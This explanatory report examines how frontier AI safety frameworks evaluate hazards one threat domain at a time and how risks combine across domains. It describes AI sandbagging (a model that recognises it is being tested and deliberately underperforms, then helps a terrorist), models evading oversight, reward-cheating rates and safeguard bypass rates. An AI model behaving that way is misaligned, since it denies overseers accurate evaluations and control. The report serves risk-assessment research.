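# Assessing combined AI hazards when evaluations are split by threat domain

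## What does it mean to evaluate AI hazards one domain at a time?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and some governments run their own tests. Nearly all of this testing is divided by category of harm. One group of specialists examines whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, another examines whether it could carry out a cyberattack, and each group has its own tests and its own limit. Chemical regulation began in a similar way, with a safe level for each substance. Regulators later moved, slowly and with many disputes, towards assessing substances together, because people are exposed to chemicals in mixtures.

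The same worry arises for AI, as an invented case shows. A small criminal group wants to extort money from a water company by threatening its supply, and it consults a new model that has passed all its tests. The model stays below the developer's limits for cyberattack and chemical weapons because it cannot break into a well-defended network unaided or guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon. It is also no more persuasive than a competent human con artist. But it can write a message good enough to get one employee's password, so the group no longer has to break into the network. Routine technical help is then enough to find the treatment controls, and textbook chemistry makes the threat believable. The test results were all accurate, but the plan became feasible because a modest ability in one area removed an obstacle that the developer had relied on when setting the limit in another.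 A combined hazard is a danger like this one, which depends on two or more capabilities, models, deployments or failures together.

### The basic terms

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its most capable ("frontier") models and for responding when they reach set danger levels. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) dates the first ones to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The Forum is an industry body whose members include those two companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Sixteen companies promised such rules at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, the research organisation METR had compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety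 Policies* (2025).

Frameworks divide danger into threat domains, categories of harm with their own tests and limits. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or help a person do, in one domain. A capability threshold is the level at which the framework requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each domain. A model at "High" could significantly increase the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at "Critical" could create a way of causing severe harm that has no real precedent, and the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

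Many thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The result depends on what tools the people without the model can use. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Anthropic uses a fixed 2023 baseline for initial assessments. A model could show large uplift over either baseline and hardly any over the models that people were already using last month.

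A hazard is something that could cause harm, exposure is how much contact people have with it, and risk is the probability and severity of the resulting harm. A sealed drum of chlorine and a leaking one are the same hazard, but the leaking one carries a much higher risk. A model's skill at exploiting software flaws is also a hazard, and exposure depends on who can use the model, with which tools, and behind which safeguards. A capability evaluation mostly measures the hazard, so a high score alone is not an estimate of risk. Developers assess part of the exposure by considering how they plan to release the model, since a model that anyone can download and modify reaches people in ways that a monitored service does not.

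### Which domains the frameworks cover

The Frontier Model Forum sees consensus on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattack; and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes both models that act against their developers' intentions and models that speed up AI research. Individual companies' lists differ more than this suggests. In the table, the entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI come from METR's December 2025 comparison, while those for OpenAI and Meta show the position in 2026.

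| Framework | Threat domains |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research and development; cyber operations |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and development; misalignment |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research |
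| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research and development |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
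| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control |

OpenAI appears twice because its two documents treat persuasion differently. One sets out the company's own approach, and the other was written to meet legal requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped rating its models' persuasive abilities alongside their other dangers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), although its recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion. The revised Preparedness Framework kept three "Tracked Categories" and moved less understood dangers into "Research Categories", which according to The Decoder included autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revision's clearer categories and attention to newer threats, while others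 voiced concern.

Persuasion returned a year later as harmful manipulation, one of four categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 with California and European Union law in mind. It is the only one of the four without graded tiers of capability. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may suit influence operations better than testing before release.

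Other lists grew. Meta's first framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. In 2026, the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of control. Meta defines this as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that can affect the world significantly. By version 3.0, Google DeepMind's list had grown to include manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

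The domains also overlap more than their names suggest, and the borders between them are partly conventions. Amazon treats automated AI research as its own domain, Microsoft includes it under "advanced autonomy", and Meta lists it among the abilities that could lead to loss of control. Meta puts large-scale scams under cybersecurity, but its scenario includes grooming victims over time, which another company might well call manipulation.

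In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with a model release on 17 November, is still divided by domain, with separate chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

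Groups outside the companies also divide hazards by domain. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has separate sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and loss of control. It also covers subjects that most frameworks leave out, such as effects on jobs. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes one number per benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it reports that a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards on chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons, and that the model cheats in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks.

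### What a danger needs to get onto the list

According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks are most useful for risks with four features. The model must increase marginal risk, meaning that it adds something search engines and other existing tools do not. The harm must be severe and large in scale. There must be a credible pathway, meaning a sequence of steps from the model's capability to real harm, even if that pathway is unlikely. The harm must also come quickly or be irreversible once it starts, so that developers cannot count on warning signs and time to react.

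Meta's criteria are close to these, and a risk must meet all four. Its version of credibility also requires the company to be able to define and simulate a scenario along the pathway. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has five conditions, including measurability. A serious danger can therefore be left off a list because nobody yet knows how to test for it, or because it unfolds gradually. Meta acknowledges this and assigns gradual or partly reversible harms to its other safety processes.

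### From threat model to judgement

Evaluating a domain starts with threat modelling. Specialists consider who might want to cause a given harm, which steps they would have to take, and where a model could help them. Meta's treatment of cyberattacks shows how a threat model becomes a test.

Meta starts with outcomes to prevent, such as a cyberattack that AI has made much cheaper or easier and that causes mass casualties or heavy financial loss. It then works back to a threat scenario in which an AI system contributes substantially to a break-in at an organisation with security typical of its kind. The intruder enters the network, moves between machines, gains higher privileges and steals data. From this scenario, Meta derives the abilities a model would need, such as mapping a complex network far faster than a professional could, or writing malware that common detection tools miss.

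The first tests are simple "capture-the-flag" puzzles, where the model must exploit a flaw to find a hidden string of text. Meta measures the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If that chance is below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta rates the model "moderate or lower" and the cyberattack testing can end there. This bar is lower than it sounds, which makes sense for a test meant to rule out danger. A model that solves a puzzle with probability *p* on one attempt succeeds at least once in ten with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 0.13, or roughly one success in eight tries.

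Meta provisionally rates a model above the bar as "high" risk and will not deploy it in that form until it completes harder tests, including attacks on networks of several machines with standard defences. For example, Meta would confirm the "high" rating if the model completed at least one attack on a realistic corporate-scale network, from start to finish and without setting off an alert, within ten attempts.

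In biology, the expensive tests involve people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes between testing for a bottleneck and simulating a threat. If experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops most novices, a bottleneck assessment examines whether the model can supply that skill. In a threat simulation, which covers more of the pathway, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a core sequence of steps, and the uplift is the difference in success rates between those who have the model and those who don't. Developers can often skip both by showing that a model performs worse across the board than one already judged safe.

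Test scores alone do not settle whether a model has reached a threshold. Under OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as restated in September 2026, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August, after internal tests and expert assessments of a coming model named Astra, OpenAI concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities. It had not shown that Astra met the threshold, but it applied its strictest security requirements to work with the model and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. How a developer combines several such judgements into one decision about release is a separate question.

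### Why developers divide the work

The most obvious reason to evaluate AI hazards one domain at a time is expertise. Someone who can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work can seldom tell whether attack code would, and the tests have little in common beyond the model. Companies also can't get some of the necessary knowledge on their own. Meta notes that threat modelling for certain catastrophic risks will necessarily involve government officials.

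Secrecy is another reason to evaluate each domain separately. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it concentrates its own safeguards on biological and chemical threats. Meta withholds the full list of steps in its threat scenarios because a detailed account of an attack and the abilities it requires could help an attacker. Such material is easier to protect when few people handle it, which is a reason to let only the biologists see the biology files.

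The domains also differ in their attackers and remedies. Meta's biological scenarios range from small cells with little skill to well-resourced expert groups. Loss of control needs no attacker and could begin inside the company before any release. Against biological misuse, Meta relies heavily on refusals. Its illustrative standard is at least 80% refusals or safe answers on one set of dangerous questions, and 40% when the questioner uses known tricks to bypass the safeguards. Blanket refusal would work badly in cybersecurity, where defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, so Meta plans to offer some capabilities only to trusted customers.

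Evaluating each domain separately also makes it clearer who is responsible for it. OpenAI maintains a threat model for each Tracked Category, and an internal Safety Advisory Group approves it. If a biological test turns out to have missed something, people know which threat model to correct and which threshold to revisit. It would be harder to assign responsibility for a danger that spans three domains.

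Law now reinforces the practice of evaluating hazards by domain. OpenAI's four legal categories match the harms that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, which is the language of California's Senate Bill 53. The European code also requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A signatory that preferred to assess several harms jointly would still have to define separate tiers for each.

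## How do frameworks turn separate domain results into one decision?

The simplest decision rule is in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). This version merges version 3.0's machine-learning research and misalignment domains, leaving four domains in total. Google calls its thresholds for severe harm "Critical Capability Levels", and version 3.1 added "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and release, because it should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to the harmful scenarios.

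If a model reaches a level, Google reviews the safeguards against that danger. It considers how well they work, how widely it plans to release the model, what other public models can already do, and how often people have attempted that kind of misuse. The framework describes only the safeguards needed for the particular level reached, although Google may add stricter ones for other reasons. Google comes close to a joint judgement when it says it will call the safeguards adequate if, for the levels the model has reached, release adds an acceptable amount to the likelihood of harm. That test could cover two levels together, but it excludes any domain in which the model fell just short.

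### Why only the largest ratio counts

Suppose evaluators could express each result as a ratio *c*/*T*, where *c* is the model's capability in a domain and *T* is that domain's threshold. Google accepts a model without further review if every ratio is below 1, so only the largest ratio affects the outcome. The table applies this rule to three invented models.

| Model | CBRN | Cyber | Manipulation | AI research | Largest ratio | Sum | Outcome |
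|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.25 | Accepted |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.80 | Accepted |
| C | 1.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 1.32 | Further review |

Model B has four near misses and gets the same result as model A, which has one. Model C needs further review although its ratios add up to about a third of B's. (Toxicologists use a similar sum, the hazard index, for mixtures of chemicals.) Nobody can calculate these ratios today because Google describes its levels in words. The reasoning applies whatever the units, because a list of separate limits doesn't account for the number of near misses.

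Google's early-warning system reduces the problem a little. The company sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical levels, and when a model crosses one, experts assess how close it is to the Critical level. Model B might set off four alerts and model A only one, so staff would presumably notice the difference. But each alert is meant to catch a model that might reach one particular level before the next full assessment, and the response concerns that level. If the model is found to be far from it, Google may move the alert threshold.

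Scoring just below several thresholds would matter even if the hazards never combined. Suppose each threshold marks the point where a model adds a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe in that domain. A model just below all four thresholds would then add nearly 4% a year in total (1 − 0.99^4, if the four dangers are independent). Measurement errors also accumulate. If the model has a 10% chance of actually being over each threshold, and the errors are independent, the chance that it is over at least one is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. The errors may instead share a cause, such as evaluators failing to draw out the model's full abilities. If they were perfectly correlated, that chance would be only 10%, but if the model were over one threshold, it would be over all four.

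Meta's screening test for cyberattack uses the same logic inside a single domain. The 75% bar applies to each category of puzzle separately, so a model that scores 74% in every category gets the same rating as one that scores 74% in one category and zero in the rest. Yet a real break-in needs several of these skills in sequence, and the first model is more likely to manage it. Above the bar, a single provisional "high" rating is also enough to hold up release of the model in that form.

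OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also attaches safeguards to each category separately. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that was good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking would not trigger them. Some of the abilities most likely to matter across domains have no thresholds. The Research Categories in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* include long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, for which the company was still developing threat models and tests.

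### A European requirement to judge the whole

European rules go further by including an overall risk determination, a judgement on a model's total risk in addition to the judgement on each domain. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers them a way to comply. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, requires signatories to determine whether each systemic risk is acceptable and also whether "the overall systemic risk" is.

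The code's glossary does not define overall systemic risk, and the code gives no method for calculating it. Measure 4.1 does not expressly exclude a reading in which a signatory declares the overall risk acceptable whenever each separate risk is acceptable, which would reduce the measure to the largest-ratio rule. This is a poor reading, because it makes the words about overall risk redundant, and signatories must also justify how their criteria ensure that the overall risk is acceptable.

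Measure 4.1 also requires signatories to include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out its abilities, and attackers who get past the safeguards. A generous margin would give some protection against combined hazards too, but the code's examples all describe ways the assessment of a single risk could go wrong.

The appendices deal with combinations more directly. One lists characteristics that signatories must consider when they identify risks, including "compounding or cascading", meaning one risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions. Another lists possible sources of risk, including access to tools and collusion or coordination failures between AI models. The glossary defines a source as a factor that may cause systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors".

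All of this applies when a signatory decides which risks to study. A developer that spots a danger spanning hacking and manipulation can name it as a further systemic risk, write scenarios for it, and judge it by criteria other than capability tiers if tiers don't suit. The code can therefore accommodate a combined hazard, but only if someone identifies it. The four risks that signatories must always consider are CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

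The code also lets signatories skip some work, including outside evaluation, for a model that is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. It makes this comparison separately for each risk, using benchmarks of general ability and of skills specific to that risk. A model could therefore qualify for less work on cyberattack risk while being more persuasive than the older model, unless the developer could have foreseen that persuasion would materially raise that risk. Comparing every ability could be a sound way to handle combinations, because if a new model is no better than the old one at anything, no mixture of its abilities should be more dangerous.

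### Has any developer published a method?

The published frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain how to combine the separate judgements into an overall one. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, a public summary of how it follows the code, OpenAI decides whether to accept the remaining risk by reviewing the tiers for each category and adding safety margins. It leans towards caution within a category, as it did with Astra's cyber capabilities. But it estimates probability and severity only for CBRN, cyberattack and loss of control, so any total would leave out manipulation.

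OpenAI may have an unpublished method, since the code gives the European AI Office access to signatories' unredacted frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, offers little help on this point. In its summary, the developer commits to analysing each risk and the overall risk, but the tiers, safeguards and acceptance decisions that follow are all for individual risks.

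Anthropic has gone furthest towards assessing the risks together. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Cyber operations, which version 2.2 included, are no longer on the list. The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must estimate the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

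Total risk matters more under Anthropic's policy than under Google's rule because Anthropic weighs risks against benefits. If Anthropic compared all the benefits of releasing a model with the biological risk, then with the misalignment risk, and so on, it would count the same benefits several times and could approve a model whose combined risks outweighed them. Yet the policy's only instruction on the overall assessment is a sentence saying that Anthropic will provide one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being just as risky.

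In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the overall assessment in a chapter of "cross-cutting content", alongside a section on how AI research could accelerate. According to the contents list, the overall assessment, the next section and the appendices all began on page 91, so the assessment took up less than a page. The chapters on individual threats filled most of the report.

The August report again rates each threat separately. None of its four ratings is above "low", although two had risen, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. The other increase shows how evidence from one section can affect the rating in another. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very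 low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Verbal risk ratings are hard to combine. Four risks rated "low" might add up to a low overall risk or a higher one, depending on how much probability "low" covers and whether the threats make one another more likely. The European code accepts verbal scores as risk estimates, so any signatory could face this difficulty.

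Anthropic's thresholds do account for one way that progress in one domain can raise the danger in others. The company watches automated AI research because faster progress could make all the other threats develop very quickly. Google likewise calls this ability a cross-cutting factor that could raise the risk of misuse and misalignment. Neither company has an equivalent rule for persuasion, for example.

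Outside reviewers could look for gaps between the sections, but so far their work has also followed the report's divisions. The policy allows Anthropic to split a report among reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a single threat in the February report. It found that Anthropic had based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for the models. A reviewer assigned only that section has no particular reason to ask how automated R&D might affect the risk from biological weapons.

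### Advice to test for interactions

Under its original Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to track several categories of catastrophic risk and record the level in each before and after safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a February report from the University of California, Berkeley, found that OpenAI acknowledged the risk from interacting capabilities but did not explicitly include it when designing its thresholds for CBRN weapons. OpenAI revised the framework two months later and kept the categories separate.

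Raman and colleagues advise developers to evaluate interactions between capabilities and between models, using both standard benchmarks and tests in which experts play the attacker. They advise this because models often work alongside other models and systems, so testing each one alone may underestimate the risk. They note that both the US standards agency NIST and the UK's science and technology department recommend studying how frontier models interact with specialised AI tools that could make CBRN attacks more likely.

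The report's own thresholds are nonetheless arranged by category, which suggests that the advice is hard to follow. Its clearest example of an interaction is a model that recognises it is being tested and deliberately does badly on questions about CBRN weapons. The developer concludes that the model is harmless and releases it widely, and the model then helps a terrorist. Because the model's ability to deceive lowers its measured CBRN score, adding up the scores from each domain would not reveal the danger either. Raman and colleagues call this a cross-cutting risk and recommend a separate threshold for it, under which a model should not be able to deceive its evaluators substantially and persistently.

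They also recommend setting thresholds well below the point of severe danger. This would catch some combined hazards, but it would also restrict some models that don't have a dangerous combination of capabilities. If the four ratios in the table become dangerous together when their sum reaches 2, a developer using only separate limits would have to halve each threshold to exclude every dangerous mixture. This would restrict a model that scored 0.6 in cybersecurity and close to zero elsewhere, which may be the kind of model network defenders want.

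### The defence from whole pathways

Defenders of current practice can reply that the largest-ratio criticism rests on a misunderstanding of what a threshold measures. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each Critical level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. If a path requires scientific knowledge, planning and the use of laboratory software, one threshold covers all three, instead of a separate limit for each. Google also says that its assessments will necessarily cover cross-domain skills such as reasoning and tool use, and it tries to test models with the additional software and computing power that users are likely to give them.

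On this view, each step in a pathway gets a ratio of what the model can do to what the step requires, and the pathway's score is the smallest of these ratios. The model's danger is the highest score across all the pathways. This is more sensible than adding up scores regardless of what they measure. A model with three times the chemical knowledge an attack requires still cannot make the attack possible if it gives no help with a production step that the attackers cannot manage themselves. Similarly, model B's four near misses would not create a new pathway to disaster if no plausible attack drew on more than one of them.

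The defence works well when specialists have foreseen the pathway and can test it as a whole. Meta's hardest cyber test requires a model to attack a realistic corporate network from start to finish, so it measures the combined effect of many skills without needing a formula to combine them. Some thresholds also combine abilities explicitly. A model reaches Google's Tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness" when it understands its circumstances, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control combine skill at long tasks with skill at avoiding detection, but the descriptions don't specify where to place a model that is excellent at one and poor at the other.

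It works less well for a plan that belongs to no single domain. Google develops its scenarios for each of its four domains, and the invented plot against the water company in the previous section would not fit within any one of them. A good cyber threat model would probably cover the deceptive message, but the chemical weapons specialists would have no reason to flag textbook chemistry. Each team could do its job properly and still not consider the whole plan.

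A narrow view of the pathway can mislead an assessment even within one domain. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace the human experts whose scarcity is currently the main barrier. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worried that this covers only one route to such a weapon. The weakest-step calculation also assumes that nobody else can supply what the model lacks. An attacker who can hire a technician or use a specialised biological tool may need much less from the model than the threshold implies.

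Safeguards can also leave a gap, because a company applies them to the domain in which a model reached the limit. Suppose a model reaches Google's Critical level for cyberattack but not for manipulation. The framework then requires measures against its use for hacking, and a filter built for that purpose would look for malicious code. It might well let through a polite message to an employee, even if that message is the first step of the same attack.

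The most serious weakness is that the smallest set of capabilities depends on everything else the model can do. In the water-company plot, a persuasive message replaced most of the hacking. As persuasion improves, the cyber threshold should fall, even if nothing has changed in cybersecurity. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A new model could change the smallest set within months, but the change would first appear in the manipulation results, and a score below the manipulation limit prompts no one to revisit the cyber threshold.

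## In what ways can AI hazards combine?

In the water-company plot, skill at deception makes up for weak hacking. Hazards can also combine when the abilities involved are unrelated, and sometimes when nobody intends any harm. Some risks add, some multiply, and some depend on a weakness that several safeguards share. Six mechanisms are worth distinguishing, because a test that would catch one can miss another.

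### One plan that needs skills from several domains

A serious attack usually takes several steps, and the attacker has to get through all of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett and colleagues, uses this structure to model nine kinds of cyberattack. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on stand for success at each step, the chance that the whole attack works is

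P(success) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

Here P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) is the chance of completing the second step after completing the first. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing both is the product of their separate probabilities.

Suppose the plot against the water company has two hard steps: tricking an employee out of a password and finding a way from the office network to the treatment controls. Without a model, the group has a 0.1 chance of succeeding at each step, so the plan works with probability 0.01. A new model raises both chances to 0.3, so the plan works with probability 0.09. If the model had helped with only one step, the probability would have been 0.03.

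Suppose the developer will accept a model as long as no such plot has more than a 5% chance of working. The manipulation specialists find that the model makes the first step easier, assume the second is as hard as before, and estimate a 3% chance. The cybersecurity specialists find that the model makes the second step easier, assume the first is as hard as before, and also estimate 3%. Both teams approve the model, but the real chance is 9%. Each team measured its own step correctly but used the wrong baseline for the other step, because an attacker who uses the model to write the message can also use it to explore the network.

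The joint gain of eight percentage points is twice the sum of the two separate gains because the two threefold improvements multiply. The effect is larger for plans with more steps. A model that raises the chance of success at each of five steps by half makes overall success about 7.6 times as likely (1.5^5), provided no step was already close to certain.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the steps are independent, which they often aren't. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, that most current risk models assume independence, although a model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. The assumption can make a plan look less dangerous than it is. Suppose evaluators think it equally likely that a model gives attackers a 0.1 chance of success at each of two steps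 or a 0.5 chance at each. The average chance at each step is 0.3, and multiplying the averages gives 0.09. The correct expectation is the average of 0.01 and 0.25, which is 0.13. Modelling these correlations soon becomes laborious, since five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have forty-five.

Barrett and colleagues partly address this problem by making the chance at each step depend on the model's benchmark score. But they had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (deceiving people to gain access), so they extrapolated from two hacking benchmarks. Their estimates would therefore hardly change for a model that had improved only at deception.

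*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends tracing pathways both forward from what a system can do and backward from the harm. Working backward is particularly useful for finding combined hazards, because an assessor who starts from a failed water supply has no reason to consider only cybersecurity causes.

### When one hard step cancels the effect

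Combining abilities adds nothing if the plan also contains a step that the model can't help with and the attackers can't manage alone. A plan is never more likely to succeed than its hardest necessary step. If a mechanical limiter at the water plant makes it impossible to overdose the supply by remote command, the chance of poisoning anyone that way is zero with or without the model. If the third step is possible but very hard, with a probability of 0.001, the plan's chances rise ninefold, but only from 1 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000.

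*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines bottleneck analysis as a search for the stage of a causal chain where an intervention would best disrupt the whole chain, or where AI would give the greatest advantage. This idea underlies the claim that one threshold can cover a whole pathway.

The argument fails, though, if the step is not really necessary. The extortionists only need the company to believe them, so a limiter that prevents poisoning may not prevent extortion. Attackers may also have two ways of completing a step. If either method is enough, they can try both, and their attempts are independent, the chance of completing the step is

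P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B)

If a group has only a 0.05 chance of getting into a network through a technical break-in, that step looks like a bottleneck to cybersecurity specialists. If the group can also send a deceptive message with a 0.4 chance of getting it in, and the two attempts are independent, its overall chance rises to 0.43. With time for only one attempt, it will choose the message and still have a 0.4 chance. Getting into the network is then no longer a bottleneck, but the specialists' test results don't change because the technical break-in is as difficult as before.

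In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against calculating risk by multiplying every factor that seems relevant, such as capability, autonomy, access to tools and persistence, because a zero for any factor would make the whole score zero. A model without tools can still act through people who follow its advice, and a single brief action can have lasting consequences. Only the steps necessary for a given pathway to harm should be multiplied.

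Progress on the easier steps also has little effect until a bottleneck is removed. Suppose a model has already raised the chance of success at each of the first two steps from 0.1 to 0.3, and the attackers then hire someone who raises the third from 0.001 to 0.5. The plan's chance of success rises to 0.045, but it would have risen to only 0.005 if the first two steps had stayed at 0.1. An evaluation that found negligible uplift before the hire could have been accurate at the time, but it would be a poor guide to what the model contributes afterwards.

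### An ability that strengthens the others

Some abilities raise the danger in every other domain. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) apply ideas from safety engineering to Google DeepMind's first framework, which covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. They regard machine-learning research as a potential common cause, or "enabler", of danger in the other three. Autonomy could also be a common cause of many harms, but they point out that an autonomous system might equally produce pictures of cats or search for biological signs of cancer. They conclude that nobody can assess the risk of autonomy without knowing the application.

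A single AI ability can raise several of the factors that determine harm. Barrett and colleagues' models of cyberattacks estimate yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. An AI system that could work unattended might raise all four, for example by letting less skilled people take part and letting each attacker reach more targets. If every factor rose by half, expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5^4), but a cybersecurity test that measured only the chance of success would show a 50% increase.

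Faster AI research shortens the time that test results in other threat domains remain useful. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and sets its safety margins to cover six months of expected progress. If AI research then doubles in speed, the margins run out after three months in biology, cybersecurity and manipulation alike. Repeating the biological test on the day research sped up would not reveal the problem, because the score would be the same as before.

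Sienicki and Sienicki call faster research a possible "risk amplifier" but note that it could also improve evaluations and defences. A company can respond by testing more often or by delaying a release until its safeguards are ready. Both depend on somebody using the AI research result to change the biologists' timetable, and separate thresholds alone don't make anyone responsible for doing that.

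### Separate risks that add up

Risks can also add up when the dangers have no connection at all, as they did for the model just below four thresholds. If several independent events have yearly probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If five independent hazards each have a 1% chance of occurring in a year, the chance that at least one occurs is about 4.9% a year and about 39% over ten years. To keep the yearly total at 1%, a developer would have to hold each risk to about 0.2%.

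If a developer expands its list from five domains to ten and keeps the 1% annual limit for each, a model could pass every test while its total risk was 9.6% a year. The longer list is still an improvement, because the five added dangers existed before anyone listed them. But a developer that adds domains without tightening its limits is in effect accepting a higher total risk from the dangers it knows about.

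Dependence between the five events, each with a 1% chance per year, changes the chance of at least one occurring within fairly narrow bounds. That chance would be 1% if all five always occurred together and 5% if no two could occur in the same year. Sienicki and Sienicki show that expected losses add whether or not the events are independent, as long as nobody counts the same damage twice. If each event would cause a $10 billion loss, the combined expected loss is $500 million a year. Independence does affect how often losses occur together, and a business that could survive any one of them might not survive two.

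Adding up separate estimates of harm understates the total when one event makes another more damaging. A cyberattack on hospitals kills more people during an epidemic than in a quiet month, so an estimate that considers the attack in isolation is too low.

Jackson and colleagues argue that the space of possible AI harms is so large that any set of risk models covers only part of it, and that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the total risk. Adding up the known risks is still useful for deciding that a model is too dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

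### Safeguards that fail together

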